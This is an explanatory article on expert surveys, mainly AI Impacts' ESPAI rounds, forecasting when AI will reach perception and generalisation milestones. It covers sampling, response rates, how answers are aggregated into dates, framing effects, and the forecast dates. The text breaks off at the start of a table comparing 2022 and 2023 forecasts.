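# Expert Surveys on When AI Will Match Human Perception and Generalisation

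## What do the surveys ask, and who answers them?

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), people who publish AI research estimate when broad changes will happen, such as the automation of all human work, and when machines will be able to do a few dozen specific tasks, or milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. About ten of the milestones concern perception (making sense of sights and sounds) and generalisation (coping with things a machine has not encountered before).

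One of the ten is about sorting pictures. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a machine has to correctly group images of previously unseen objects into classes, such as "teapot" or "platypus". It may first train on a similar collection that people have already sorted, as long as the classes in that collection are completely different. The new classes should resemble those in ImageNet, a large public set of photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. Half of the respondents estimate how many years will pass before the chance of success reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate how likely success is within 10, 20 and 50 years.

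The full question includes no sample pictures or pass mark, so each respondent has to decide how many classes there are and how many mistakes "correctly" allows.

### Some machine learning the questions take for granted

Most of the systems respondents have in mind are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs examples through the network and changes those numbers a little each time to move the output closer to the right answer. In labelled data, someone has attached the right answer to every example, such as the word "lorry" to a photograph of one. A standard image classifier can choose only among the classes in its training data. If the labels covered only cats and lorries, it will classify a picture of a platypus as one or the other.

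The milestone on sorting pictures may be achievable because the network turns each image into a list of numbers, which researchers call an embedding, before it names the image. Training tends to give similar images similar lists. If each list is a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions, photographs of lorries end up in one area and photographs of cats in another. To some extent this also works for things outside the training data. Photographs of two platypuses may end up near each other even though the network has no label for them, and a second program can then search the map for clusters.

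Generalisation is good performance on cases that differ from those used in training, and it comes in degrees. The mildest is handling new photographs of cats after training on others, which any useful classifier can do. Coping with a change in conditions, such as street noise in a recording after training on clean speech, is harder. A change in the problem itself is harder still, such as classes that had no labels, a game with different rules, or a list far longer than any in the training set. Most of the milestones below are of this last kind.

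Researchers also care about how much experience a machine needs to do well. In 2016, AI Impacts added a note to one question saying that deep networks (neural networks with many layers) often needed hundreds of examples to learn a classification task. By contrast, a person who has seen one picture of a platypus can usually recognise another.

### The milestones on perception and generalisation

In condensed form, the ten tasks are these:

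- **Unseen objects:** group pictures of unfamiliar things into classes, after training on other classes.
- **One picture:** recognise a new object in real scenes as well as a typical person, after a single labelled image.
- **New viewpoint:** turn a short video into a 3D model that yields a realistic video from a substantially different angle.
- **Speech in noise:** transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person.
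- **Random game:** play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice, after less than ten minutes of play.
- **Atari in twenty minutes:** beat novices at half of all Atari games after twenty minutes of practice, with no game-specific knowledge.
- **Angry Birds:** play new levels of this catapult puzzle game better than the best human players.
- **Long lists:** learn to sort lists of numbers much larger than any in the training data.
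- **Subtitles:** translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films.
- **Unknown language:** translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, from one document that also exists in another language.

The standard of comparison differs from task to task. A machine has to match a typical person at transcription, a novice at the random game, the best players in the world at Angry Birds and a team of specialists at the unknown language. The tasks involving unseen objects and the new viewpoint have no human comparison, only the words "correctly" and "realistic". The resulting dates are therefore not points on a single scale of human-level ability, and a late date may be due as much to a demanding standard as to the difficulty of the problem.

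### What "feasible" means

Respondents estimate when a task will be feasible, rather than when somebody will do it. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once at least one of the labs with the most resources could, in less than a year, build a system that does it. It tells respondents to ignore whether any lab would want to build one.

A task can become feasible long before anyone achieves it. Another milestone in the survey is a two-legged robot that beats the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. A lab might be able to build such a robot for years before it saw a reason to. Even a lab that started on the first day it was feasible could take eleven months to finish, so demonstrations should normally come after the date that respondents have in mind.

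This makes the forecasts hard to check. A working system shows that the task was feasible by then, and quite possibly some months earlier, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the task was infeasible, because nobody may have tried to build it. Showing that a forecast was too early means arguing that even a well-funded lab could not have built the system by the predicted date.

The definition of "feasible" also sets no condition on price or everyday use, whereas ESPAI's question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that needs a warehouse of computers to transcribe one noisy conversation would count as feasible if a leading lab could build it within the year.

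In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept every task from 2016, whether or not they would have judged it already achieved (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). This keeps the rounds comparable, but it also means that some respondents may have been guessing the future date of something that had already happened.

### Four rounds and a separate survey

Surveys of experts on the future of AI go back at least to 2009, but the early ones mostly concerned human-level AI as a whole. The 2016 survey added questions about narrow tasks, most of which nobody had forecast before, to AI Impacts' knowledge. Grace and John Salvatier ran that first round with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace describes it as the 16th "most discussed"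 paper in the world that year.

| Round | Period of answers | Source of names | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | two venues | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | two venues | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | six venues | 1,580 analysed, from 2,052 responses | 10% |

The "venues" are where the invited researchers had published. In the first two rounds these were NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 the organisers added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), which explains most of the jump in numbers. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the new venues with those from the original two and found similar opinions.

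AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers found email addresses for 20,066 people, 92% of the authors they were looking for. They offered each respondent $50, and 2,778 people answered, or 14% of those with addresses. The usual figure for the response rate is 15%, presumably because it excludes invitations that never arrived.

Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian news outlet, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 responded. They then removed people whom they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. This was better than keeping them, but it removed nearly a quarter of the responses, a large share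 for a mailing-list error. AI Impacts calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents it reported for the year before.

In 2019, between the first and second ESPAI rounds, Baobao Zhang and colleagues carried out a separate survey. They invited both people who had answered in 2016 and new participants. Their survey helps fill the six-year gap between the rounds, during which the field changed a good deal.

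Fewer people estimate each milestone than the survey's total number of respondents suggests. The full questionnaire is long (it also covers the automation of jobs, the possibility of runaway progress and the risks of advanced AI), so the organisers give each person a random part of it. Each respondent sees four of the narrow tasks. In 2023 there were 39 of these tasks, and each drew around 250 estimates. In 2016 there were 32 tasks and 352 respondents, which gives at most about 44 estimates per task on average, split evenly between the two forms of the question. The 2016 date for sorting pictures of unseen objects is therefore based on estimates from a few dozen people.

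### How far the respondents represent the field

The respondents know how AI systems work, but predicting when new ones will arrive is a different skill. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress, and they present the forecasts as one piece of evidence rather than a reliable guide. Few respondents will have worked on all four of the tasks they happened to receive; a specialist in speech recognition, for example, may have been asked about the game Angry Birds.

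If people who expect rapid progress are more likely to respond, the survey's dates will be too early, and a larger sample will not correct this. The $50 probably helped by giving people without strong views a reason to take part. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias in the 2022 and 2023 rounds and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

This is only partly reassuring, because the organisers can compare respondents and non-respondents on facts they can look up, such as employer or citation count, but not on the opinions the survey is meant to measure. Neither the low response rate nor the similar rates across groups can show whether the forecasts are skewed. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, one reader thought that a 15% response rate did not seriously undermine the main conclusions. That seems reasonable for large differences,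 such as a decade or more between two milestones, but less convincing for shifts of a year or two.

The make-up of a sample can greatly affect its forecast. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years for HLMI, against 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Grace and colleagues found a significant gap in the same direction in 2022 and 2023, based on where respondents took their undergraduate degrees. A change in the mix of nationalities among conference authors could therefore move the overall date even if no individual changed their mind. It is less clear whether the gap is as wide for narrow tasks such as transcription.

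The most worrying gap in the sample is among researchers at frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable systems. Portfolio reports that the organisers think these researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because their firms publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. This matters more here than in most opinion surveys because the questions define "feasible" by what the best-resourced labs could do within a year, and staff at those labs have seen systems that outsiders have not.

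Their absence may well push the dates later. Portfolio cites another project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI labs do. But the heads of labs have products to sell and investors to please, and their employees may be more cautious. The comparison therefore suggests the direction of the bias but can't be used to correct it.

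## How are the answers turned into a date?

For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, and the organisers calculate the single published date from everyone's pairs. The method has stayed much the same since 2016. The steps below are from the 2023 round, which has the most detailed published account.

### From three answers to a curve

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent, with equal probability, to one of two question framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in 2016, which the organisers kept so that the rounds would match. Each respondent kept the same framing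 throughout the survey to avoid confusion.

Under either framing, the answers are three points on a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the task will be feasible by a given time. The curve cannot fall, since anything feasible within 10 years is also feasible within 20. Some people nevertheless gave falling probabilities, and Grace and colleagues removed 555 such answers. They removed another 117 because the three probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These respondents had probably tried to divide 100% among the three periods. Including incomplete and non-numerical answers, Grace and colleagues removed about 1,360 of the 17,793 answers on timing, or just under 8%.

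The organisers also converted calendar years, such as 2033, to the number of years from the survey. They replaced answers of "never" or "infinity" with 100 million years, whereas in 2022 they had used the largest number that any other respondent gave.

The next step is to draw a full curve through each person's three points. Adamczewski (2024) explains why this is necessary in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data. People in the two framings answered different questions, so their raw answers cannot be averaged together. Comparing rounds is also difficult without a curve, because "within 10 years" ends in a different calendar year each time.

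The organisers use the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. If *t* is the number of years since the survey, the probability that the task is feasible by then is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ.

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1, or 100%. The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape, *k*, determines how it rises. When *k* is 1, the curve is exponential, meaning that a task that is still infeasible always has the same chance of becoming feasible in the coming year. When *k* is larger, the probability stays low at first and then climbs more steeply.

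For each respondent, a computer looks for the values of *k* and θ that minimise the squared error

E = (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²,

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the respondent's three times and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that go with them. Suppose someone gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 10 years and 90% at 20 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 3.74 gives 15%, 50% and 90% at those times, which is close. No gamma curve matches all three answers exactly, because it has only two adjustable numbers.

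Every gamma curve also starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it cannot represent the belief that a task is already feasible. Someone who believes this can only enter a very small number of years, or 100% for all three periods. The method therefore produces a future date, though perhaps a near one, even for a task that machines can already do.

### From many curves to one year

To combine the curves, the organisers take the average of everyone's probabilities at each point in time:

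F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The published date is the year in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%. This often differs from the average of the dates that respondents have in mind.

Take two respondents with exponential curves. One expects a task soon and reaches 50% after 3 years; the other reaches 50% after 30 years. Their curves are

F₁(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/3) and F₂(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/30).

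If two respondents' forecasts have medians of 3 and 30 years, and their probabilities that AI will have arrived within t years are 1 − 2^(−t/3) and 1 − 2^(−t/30), the average of those probabilities reaches 50% when 2^(−t/3) + 2^(−t/30) = 1, at about 7.8 years. The average of their medians is 16.5 years, more than twice as long.

The pooled date is so early because probabilities cannot go above 100%. After 7.8 years, the optimist's curve is at 84% and the sceptic's is at 16%, which average to 50%. The sceptic's date could be much later without changing the pooled date much. If the sceptic's median were 300 years instead of 30, the average of the medians would rise to about 150 years, but the sceptic's probability at 7.8 years would still be between 0% and 16%.

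Neither of the two people thinks the chance is close to 50% at that date. A published year of 2033 therefore does not mean that a typical researcher expects AI to do the task by then. The group may broadly agree on 2033, or it may be split between people who expect AI to do the task almost at once and people who expect it decades later.

An answer of "never" has more influence in a small group. If a third person joins the two above and writes "never", that person's curve stays at practically zero, so the other two people's probabilities have to add up to 150% before the average of all three reaches 50%. The average then takes 30 years to reach 50%, instead of 7.8. The result is the same whether "never" stands for 100 million years or one million, and Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the number either. In a group of 250, roughly the number who estimated each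 task in 2023, the effect is much smaller. If 5% of people answer "never", the aggregate reaches 50% when the average of the others reaches about 53%.

Not every survey keeps "never" answers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines would be able to do various shares of paid human work. It treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the numerical analysis. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer. Leaving these answers out makes the combined date earlier, because it removes only the latest forecasts. The ESPAI approach of keeping them seems better, because someone who thinks a task will never be feasible has still made a forecast, even if it is hard to plot.

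ESPAI's charts show two easily confused kinds of range. The bars beside the tasks run from the year the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%, and show the respondents' combined uncertainty. The shaded bands around the HLMI curves are confidence intervals, which show how precisely the survey has measured the average opinion. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the organisers calculated them by drawing 10,000 new samples from their respondents and recording how much the average curve moved. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, even though they had not come any closer to agreeing. Adamczewski points out that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

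### How the form of the question moves the date

The two framings should give the same results. Someone who thinks a task has an even chance of being feasible within 10 years should also answer 50% when asked how likely it is to be feasible by then. Each respondent gets one framing at random, so the two groups should also hold similar opinions on average.

The fixed-years framing usually produces later dates. In 2023, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years among people given the fixed-probabilities framing, and within 34 years among those given fixed years. The combined figure was 24 years, which gives the published date of 2047. The change of wording moved the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

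The effect also appears in the narrow tasks. In 2016, AI Impacts asked when a machine could compose a song good enough for the US Top 40. The fixed-probabilities group's median answer was a 50% chance in 10 years. The fixed-years group's median probability was 27.5% at 10 years and did not reach 50% until 20 years. The answers for sorting pictures of unseen objects also differed. The fixed-probabilities group's median for a 50% chance was 4.5 years, while the fixed-years group's median probability at 10 years was 50%.

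The pattern for the narrow tasks is less regular than these examples suggest. In the 2016 results, 15 of the 32 tasks have a median of exactly 10 years for a 50% chance under fixed probabilities. If the framing had no effect, the fixed-years medians for these tasks at 10 years should be close to 50%. They are lower for seven, exactly 50% for five and higher for three. One of the three is transcribing speech in noise, at 65%, but only 33 people gave estimates for that task. Each framing therefore had perhaps 16 or 17 respondents, and a few unusual ones could have reversed the result.

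In a better test, with more people, the organisers compared individual medians for the 2016 HLMI question, allowing for region, seniority, gender and citations. The forecast time to HLMI was about 29% shorter under the fixed-probabilities framing, but the margin of error runs from almost no difference to nearly half. The larger 2023 sample leaves less doubt. For the question about when machines could replace retail salespeople, Adamczewski found that the median view in the fixed-years group was an even chance by 2043. That forecast was later than about 85% of the answers in the fixed-probabilities group.

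Nobody has established why this happens. One possible reason is that respondents take hints from the numbers in a question. They may take "within 10, 20 and 50 years" as a sign that these are sensible periods to consider, and someone who would have written "4 years" cannot give that answer. Respondents may also be reluctant to give probabilities near 0% or 100%, which would raise the estimates for remote possibilities and lower them for near-certain ones, but that alone would not push all the dates in one direction.

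The organisers knew about the problem from pilot studies and from earlier forecasting research, which had found similar differences but did not clearly show which framing was more accurate. They therefore used both and averaged the results. AI Impacts has kept every framing since, so that readers can see how much the answers depend on the framing. Averaging is reasonable when nobody knows which framing is better, but it removes the error only if the two err in opposite directions by similar amounts. If one is about right, using it alone is better than averaging. The later section on accuracy covers whether either has proved more accurate so far.

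The wording of the question affects comparisons between rounds much less, so the change between rounds is easier to trust than either date. Each round divides people equally between the same two framings, so the wording should push every round's dates in roughly the same direction. In 2023, even the later of the two HLMI forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

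Comparisons between different kinds of question are riskier. ESPAI also asks about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 forecast for this was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI, although the two sound nearly the same. Before answering the labour question, respondents consider several particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may make the obstacles more vivid. AI Impacts says it is unclear whether respondents approach the narrow tasks more like HLMI or more like occupations. A date for a task and a date for a similar job should not go on the same timeline without a warning.

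### Would a different calculation give different dates?

Adamczewski varied both main steps in the 2023 analysis, the choice of curve and the method of combining the curves. He concluded that the method of combining them has a large effect on the aggregate forecast, while the choice of curve has very little.

There are two directions in which to combine curves. An analyst can choose a year and combine everyone's probabilities for that year, as ESPAI does, or choose a probability and combine the years in which people reach it. Averaging the years fails badly, as the raw answers on HLMI under fixed probabilities make clear:

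| Chance of HLMI | Median answer (years) | Mean answer (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 41 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,310 |
| 90% | 50 | 457,000 |

If four of roughly 875 people answered "never", and each answer was entered as 100 million years, that would be enough to produce the last figure. Removing the extreme answers only partly solves the problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded answers above 5,000 years, yet their mean was still 65 years until an even chance that AI systems could together do 90% of human tasks, compared with a median of 25 years. They also fitted gamma curves, but combined them using the median, which gave 24.8 years.

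The practical alternatives are the mean of the probabilities, which the ESPAI organisers use, and the median, which Adamczewski prefers. To see the difference, take three people with exponential curves whose even-chance dates are 3, 10 and 30 years. The median forecast is simply the middle person's curve, while the mean draws on all three:

| Years until the forecast reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
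| Mean of the three curves | 1.0 | 8.7 | 55 |
| Median of the three curves | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |

The mean and the median give fairly close dates for a 50% chance, but not for 10% or 90%. The mean reaches 10% sooner because most of the early probability comes from the optimist. It reaches 90% much later because the sceptic's low probabilities reduce the average. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either forecast is.

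Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, for the full automation of labour and for all four of the occupations he examined. The median forecast gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for later years, so it concentrated the probability in a narrower range of dates. The two methods gave very similar years for a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation. The choice between them therefore matters less for the usual headline date than for estimates of when a task might first become possible or when it will almost certainly be possible.

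He rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low", and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. The mean also has a good argument in its favour. If each respondent is equally likely to be right, it is natural to average their probabilities, and a small group who expect AI to do a task very soon should raise the estimated probability that it will.

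A more elaborate method is to take the geometric mean of the odds (for two numbers, the square root of their product). This gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If two people give 10% and 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the second person is more confident and gives 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. However, a single 0% forces the whole result to zero, and many respondents give exactly 0% or 100%. Adamczewski had to limit how extreme a forecast could be before using the method, and his choice of limit greatly affected the result. When he limited forecasts to between about 10% and 90%, the result resembled the ordinary mean. In effect, the published forecasts depend little on whether someone thinks an event has a 5% chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

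The choice of curve looks like a more serious problem at first. The organisers never justified using the gamma distribution, and it fits some people's answers poorly. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. This turns a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait into one in several thousand. Squared error counts this as a difference of only 10 percentage points, no worse than 50% versus 60%, so the fitting procedure misses this point to match the other two more closely. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers.

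He tried replacing the squared error with a measure that penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither changed the aggregate forecast much. He says he does not fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable, and the errors in the rest may partly cancel out.

This is reassuring for HLMI but less so for tasks that people expect within a few years. Under the fixed-years framing, the earliest point is at 10 years, so if someone thinks a task will probably be feasible before then, the estimated date depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If one person gives 80% at 10 years and 96% at 20, an exponential curve fits their answers and reaches 50% at 4.3 years. If another gives 80% and 99%, a gamma curve with a shape of 3 fits and reaches 50% at 6.2 years. A difference of three percentage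 points in the 20-year answer moves the date by almost two years. Most of Adamczewski's discussion concerns HLMI and occupations, so his finding may not carry over fully to the shortest forecasts in the survey.

Readers who disagree with any of these choices can rerun the analysis with their own. Adamczewski wrote new software for it because the earlier version required someone to run its parts by hand in an undocumented order. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts invites anyone to use the new software.

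### Extrapolating from past progress

ESPAI's third way of estimating when machines will reach human level comes from the economist Robin Hanson and does not ask for a date. Respondents name the area of AI in which they have worked longest and say how many years they have spent in it. They then estimate how far the area has advanced in that time, as a share of the distance from where it was when they started to where software would match human abilities at its tasks.

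If progress continues at the same speed, the rest is arithmetic:

years remaining = (years worked / share covered) − years worked.

Someone who has worked in speech recognition for 5 years and thinks the field has come 20% of the way would expect the whole process to take 25 years, with 20 still to go. This method is appealing because it relies on the progress respondents have seen in a field they know, rather than on a guess about the future.

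In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, not far from the 24 years people gave for HLMI when asked directly, but much shorter than the 93 years for the full automation of labour. Hanson had found that his method suggested much longer timelines than direct questions did, and the 2023 result does not fit that pattern.

It is unclear whether the 19 years measure the total time from the day the respondent started or only the time remaining. The formula that Grace and colleagues print gives the total, because it divides the years worked by the share of the distance covered. But they discuss the result as though it were the time remaining. If they did not subtract the years already worked, the figure is too long by several years for a typical respondent, since the median time in an area was 5 years.

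The estimate of the share is the weakest part. There is no agreed scale for how far, say, the image recognition of 2018 was from a human's, and small differences in judgement have large effects. If the speech researcher above had said 10% instead of 20%, the remaining time would have risen from 20 years to 45. Three respondents said their fields had made no progress, and the organisers had to replace their zeros with a tiny positive number to avoid dividing by zero. Using the median keeps such answers from distorting the result, but it doesn't correct a general tendency to see one's own field as nearer to its goal, or further from it, than it is.

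The assumption of constant speed is also doubtful. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said it had been faster in the first. If the acceleration continues, the projected dates are too late. They could be too early if the remaining work is the hardest, as it may be for a speech recogniser that handles clear recordings but not speech in a crowded café.

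Even an accurate projection for every field would not give a date for HLMI. Some respondents name a goal as their field, such as speech recognition, and others name a method, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). One successful method might be enough to automate every task while the others remained far from human level, so HLMI does not require any particular share of fields to reach human level first. Projections could in principle be more useful for the narrow milestones, since a speech researcher's estimate covers nearly the same ability as the question about transcription in noise. But Grace and colleagues give only one median across all areas, so the dates for individual abilities come only from the direct questions.

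## What dates did researchers give?

In 2016, researchers expected machines to group pictures of unseen objects within a few years. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, their median answers were a 10% chance after 2 years, 50% after 4.5 years and 90% after 6.5 years (late 2022). They expected recognising a new object after one picture to take longer, with medians of 4.5, 8 and 20 years for the same probabilities. Respondents in 2023 answered the same questions, and their combined dates for both tasks were still in the future, but less than ten years away.

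The table covers all ten tasks in the 2016 and 2023 rounds. The medians come from AI Impacts, which reports each framing separately. The 2016 aggregate forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The calendar years in brackets are counted from the start of June 2016, about halfway through the survey.

| Task | 2016 medians, fixed probabilities: years to 10 / 50 / 90% | 2016 medians, fixed years: chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | 2016 aggregate: years to 50% | 2023 aggregate: 50% by |
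|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen objects | 2 / 4.5 / 6.5 | 50 / 75 / 99% | 10 at most (2026) | 2028 at the latest |
| One picture | 4.5 / 8 / 20 | 25 / 60 / 90% | 9.4 (2025) | 2033 at the latest |
| New viewpoint | 5 / 10 / 20 | 50 / 70 / 99% | 11.6 (2028) | 2033 at the latest |
| Speech in noise | 5 / 10 / 20 | 65 / 95 / 99% | 7.8 (2024) | 2028 at the latest |
| Random game | 5 / 10 / 15 | 25 / 50 / 80% | 12.4 (2028) | 2033 at the latest |
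| Atari in twenty minutes | 2 / 5 / 10 | 40 / 75 / 95% | 6.6 (2023) | 2028 at the latest |
| Angry Birds | 2 / 4 / 6 | 90 / 95 / 99.5% | 3 (2019) | 2028 at the latest |
| Long lists | 3 / 5 / 10 | 50 / 90 / 95% | 6.2 (2022) | 2033 at the latest |
| Subtitles | 5 / 10 / 15 | 30 / 50 / 90% | 10 (2026) | 2028 at the latest |
| Unknown language | 10 / 20 / 50 | 20 / 50 / 95% | 16.6 (2033) | 2033 at the latest |

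The 2023 dates are upper limits because Grace and colleagues plotted the task forecasts on a chart and printed few of the years. They report that all but six of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. In a January 2024 preprint, they name the six, whose dates are 12 to 27 years away and which include wiring a new house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. None of the ten tasks on perception and generalisation is among the six, so all ten have dates no later than 2033.

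Five of the ten milestones should have dates no later than 2028. The chart appears to list milestones from earliest to latest, and these five come before fine-tuning a language model (giving an existing model some extra training) without human help, which researchers gave an even chance of happening by 2028.

The 2016 survey's date for the task involving unseen objects is also an upper limit. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 20 of the 32 tasks had an even chance of being achieved within ten years, and the dates for the other 31 tasks imply that this task was one of the 20.

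These dates are early compared with the rest of the survey. In 2016 the aggregate forecast was 43 years for proving publishable theorems and 33 years for writing a bestseller. The unknown-language task, the latest of the ten, was forecast to be about half as far away as the bestseller.

### How far the two framings differ

The 2016 answers on unseen objects depended heavily on the form of the question. One group's median answer was a 90% chance that the task would be feasible within 6.5 years, by the end of 2022. The other group's was a 75% chance within 20 years, which leaves a one-in-four chance that even a leading lab could not do it in 2036.

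The two groups differed even more on the random game. The fixed-probabilities group gave it a 90% chance within 15 years, while the fixed-years group gave it an 80% chance within 50 years.

For recognising an object after one picture, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance at 8 years. The fixed-years group gave 25% at 10 years and 60% at 20, which puts a 50% chance at roughly 17 years. The aggregate date of 9.4 years is much closer to the first group's answer, partly because early forecasts strongly influence the date when probabilities are averaged. The aggregate alone doesn't show that half of the respondents gave answers pointing to a much later date.

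The groups agreed on two tasks, giving a 50% chance that AI could do the new viewpoint task within 10 years and the unknown language task within 20. Each group had only about 16 to 22 people, so some of this agreement may be luck.

AI Impacts also took each median separately, so a row of three figures does not describe any one person's forecast. The person who gave the median date for a 10% chance may have given a date far from the median for a 90% chance.

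### What happened to the dates after 2016?

The order of the tasks changed little between 2016 and 2023. In both rounds, Angry Birds had the earliest date of the ten, the random game the second latest and the unknown language the latest. The main exception is learning to sort long lists, which had an earlier date than speech in noise, one picture and the new viewpoint in 2016 but a later date than all three in 2023. Only 44 people estimated it in 2016, so the change may be partly due to chance.

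The 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), is harder to compare with the others. It used 18 milestones from the 2016 survey and added four. Each respondent forecast three milestones, which gave an average of 36.5 forecasts per milestone. The question also changed from when a milestone would be feasible to when somebody would achieve it and make it public, because a public achievement is easier to verify.

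This stricter condition should produce later dates, but the dates for 13 of the 18 milestones moved earlier. The even-chance date for writing a bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier date under a harder condition must reflect a change of opinion. A later date could also reflect time that respondents added for a lab to build the system and announce it.

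Angry Birds is one of the ambiguous shifts. Its predicted date moved from mid-2020 to late 2022, and respondents could easily have added those roughly two years to allow for building and announcing a winning program. The statistical evidence for the shifts as a whole is also mixed, because the two samples differ significantly under some tests but not others.

The 2016 dates in that comparison differ from those in the table above, although both sets come from the same answers. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's forecast, as ESPAI does, but then took the curves' median shape and median scale instead of averaging the probabilities. For beating professional game testers at every Atari game, this gives an even chance in late 2033, while the original analysis gave 8.8 years, or 2025. The choice of method moves the date for this task by more than eight years, but it made little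 difference to the 50% date for HLMI. A gap between dates from the two analyses does not by itself show that opinion changed.

The later ESPAI rounds moved in the opposite direction from the 2019 survey. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of 18 tasks from 2016 had later dates in 2022 and 2023, and 3 had earlier ones. They call these the 18 tasks "asked in 2016", but the 2016 survey had 32 tasks, and they do not explain the smaller number.

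The most likely explanation is that they used the 18 tasks on the main chart of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The organisers chose those tasks because a short label could describe them accurately. If this is right, the comparison includes only two of the ten tasks on perception and generalisation, speech in noise and Angry Birds. It would provide no evidence about the tasks involving unseen objects, one picture or a new viewpoint, so citing "15 of 18" as a finding about image recognition would be a mistake.

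Part of the shift is also automatic, because the fitted curves can only produce future dates. For four of the 18 charted tasks, the dates given in 2016 had already passed by October 2023, so the new dates had to be later whatever the new respondents believed. Those tasks were Angry Birds, winning the World Series of Poker, folding laundry and beating the best players at the video game StarCraft 2. The same applies to long lists and Atari in twenty minutes, which are not on the chart. The section on accuracy covers whether the 2016 dates were too early or the tasks were already feasible.

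### What changed between 2022 and 2023?

The 2022 and 2023 rounds are easier to compare because they used the same wording for 32 tasks. ChatGPT came out between them. In the aggregate forecasts, the dates for 21 of the tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. The date for human-level AI as a whole (HLMI) moved far more, by 13 years.

Grace and colleagues compared trimmed means to check whether the shifts could be due to chance. A trimmed mean is an average that leaves out a fixed share of the lowest answers and the same share of the highest. Suppose ten people give the following numbers of years: 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10, 20 and "never", which counts as 100 million. The ordinary average is about 10 million years. Without the two lowest and two highest answers, the average is 6.3 years.

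The procedure, Yuen's test, compares the gap between two trimmed means with the gap that random variation among respondents would normally produce. Grace and colleagues used a version that estimates this variation by repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers. They tested only the fixed-probabilities group, who gave a number of years directly. Positive figures mean the 2023 respondents expected a shorter wait.

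| Task | Reduction in the wait, 2022 to 2023 (years) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen objects | 0.23 | −1.79 to 2.25 |
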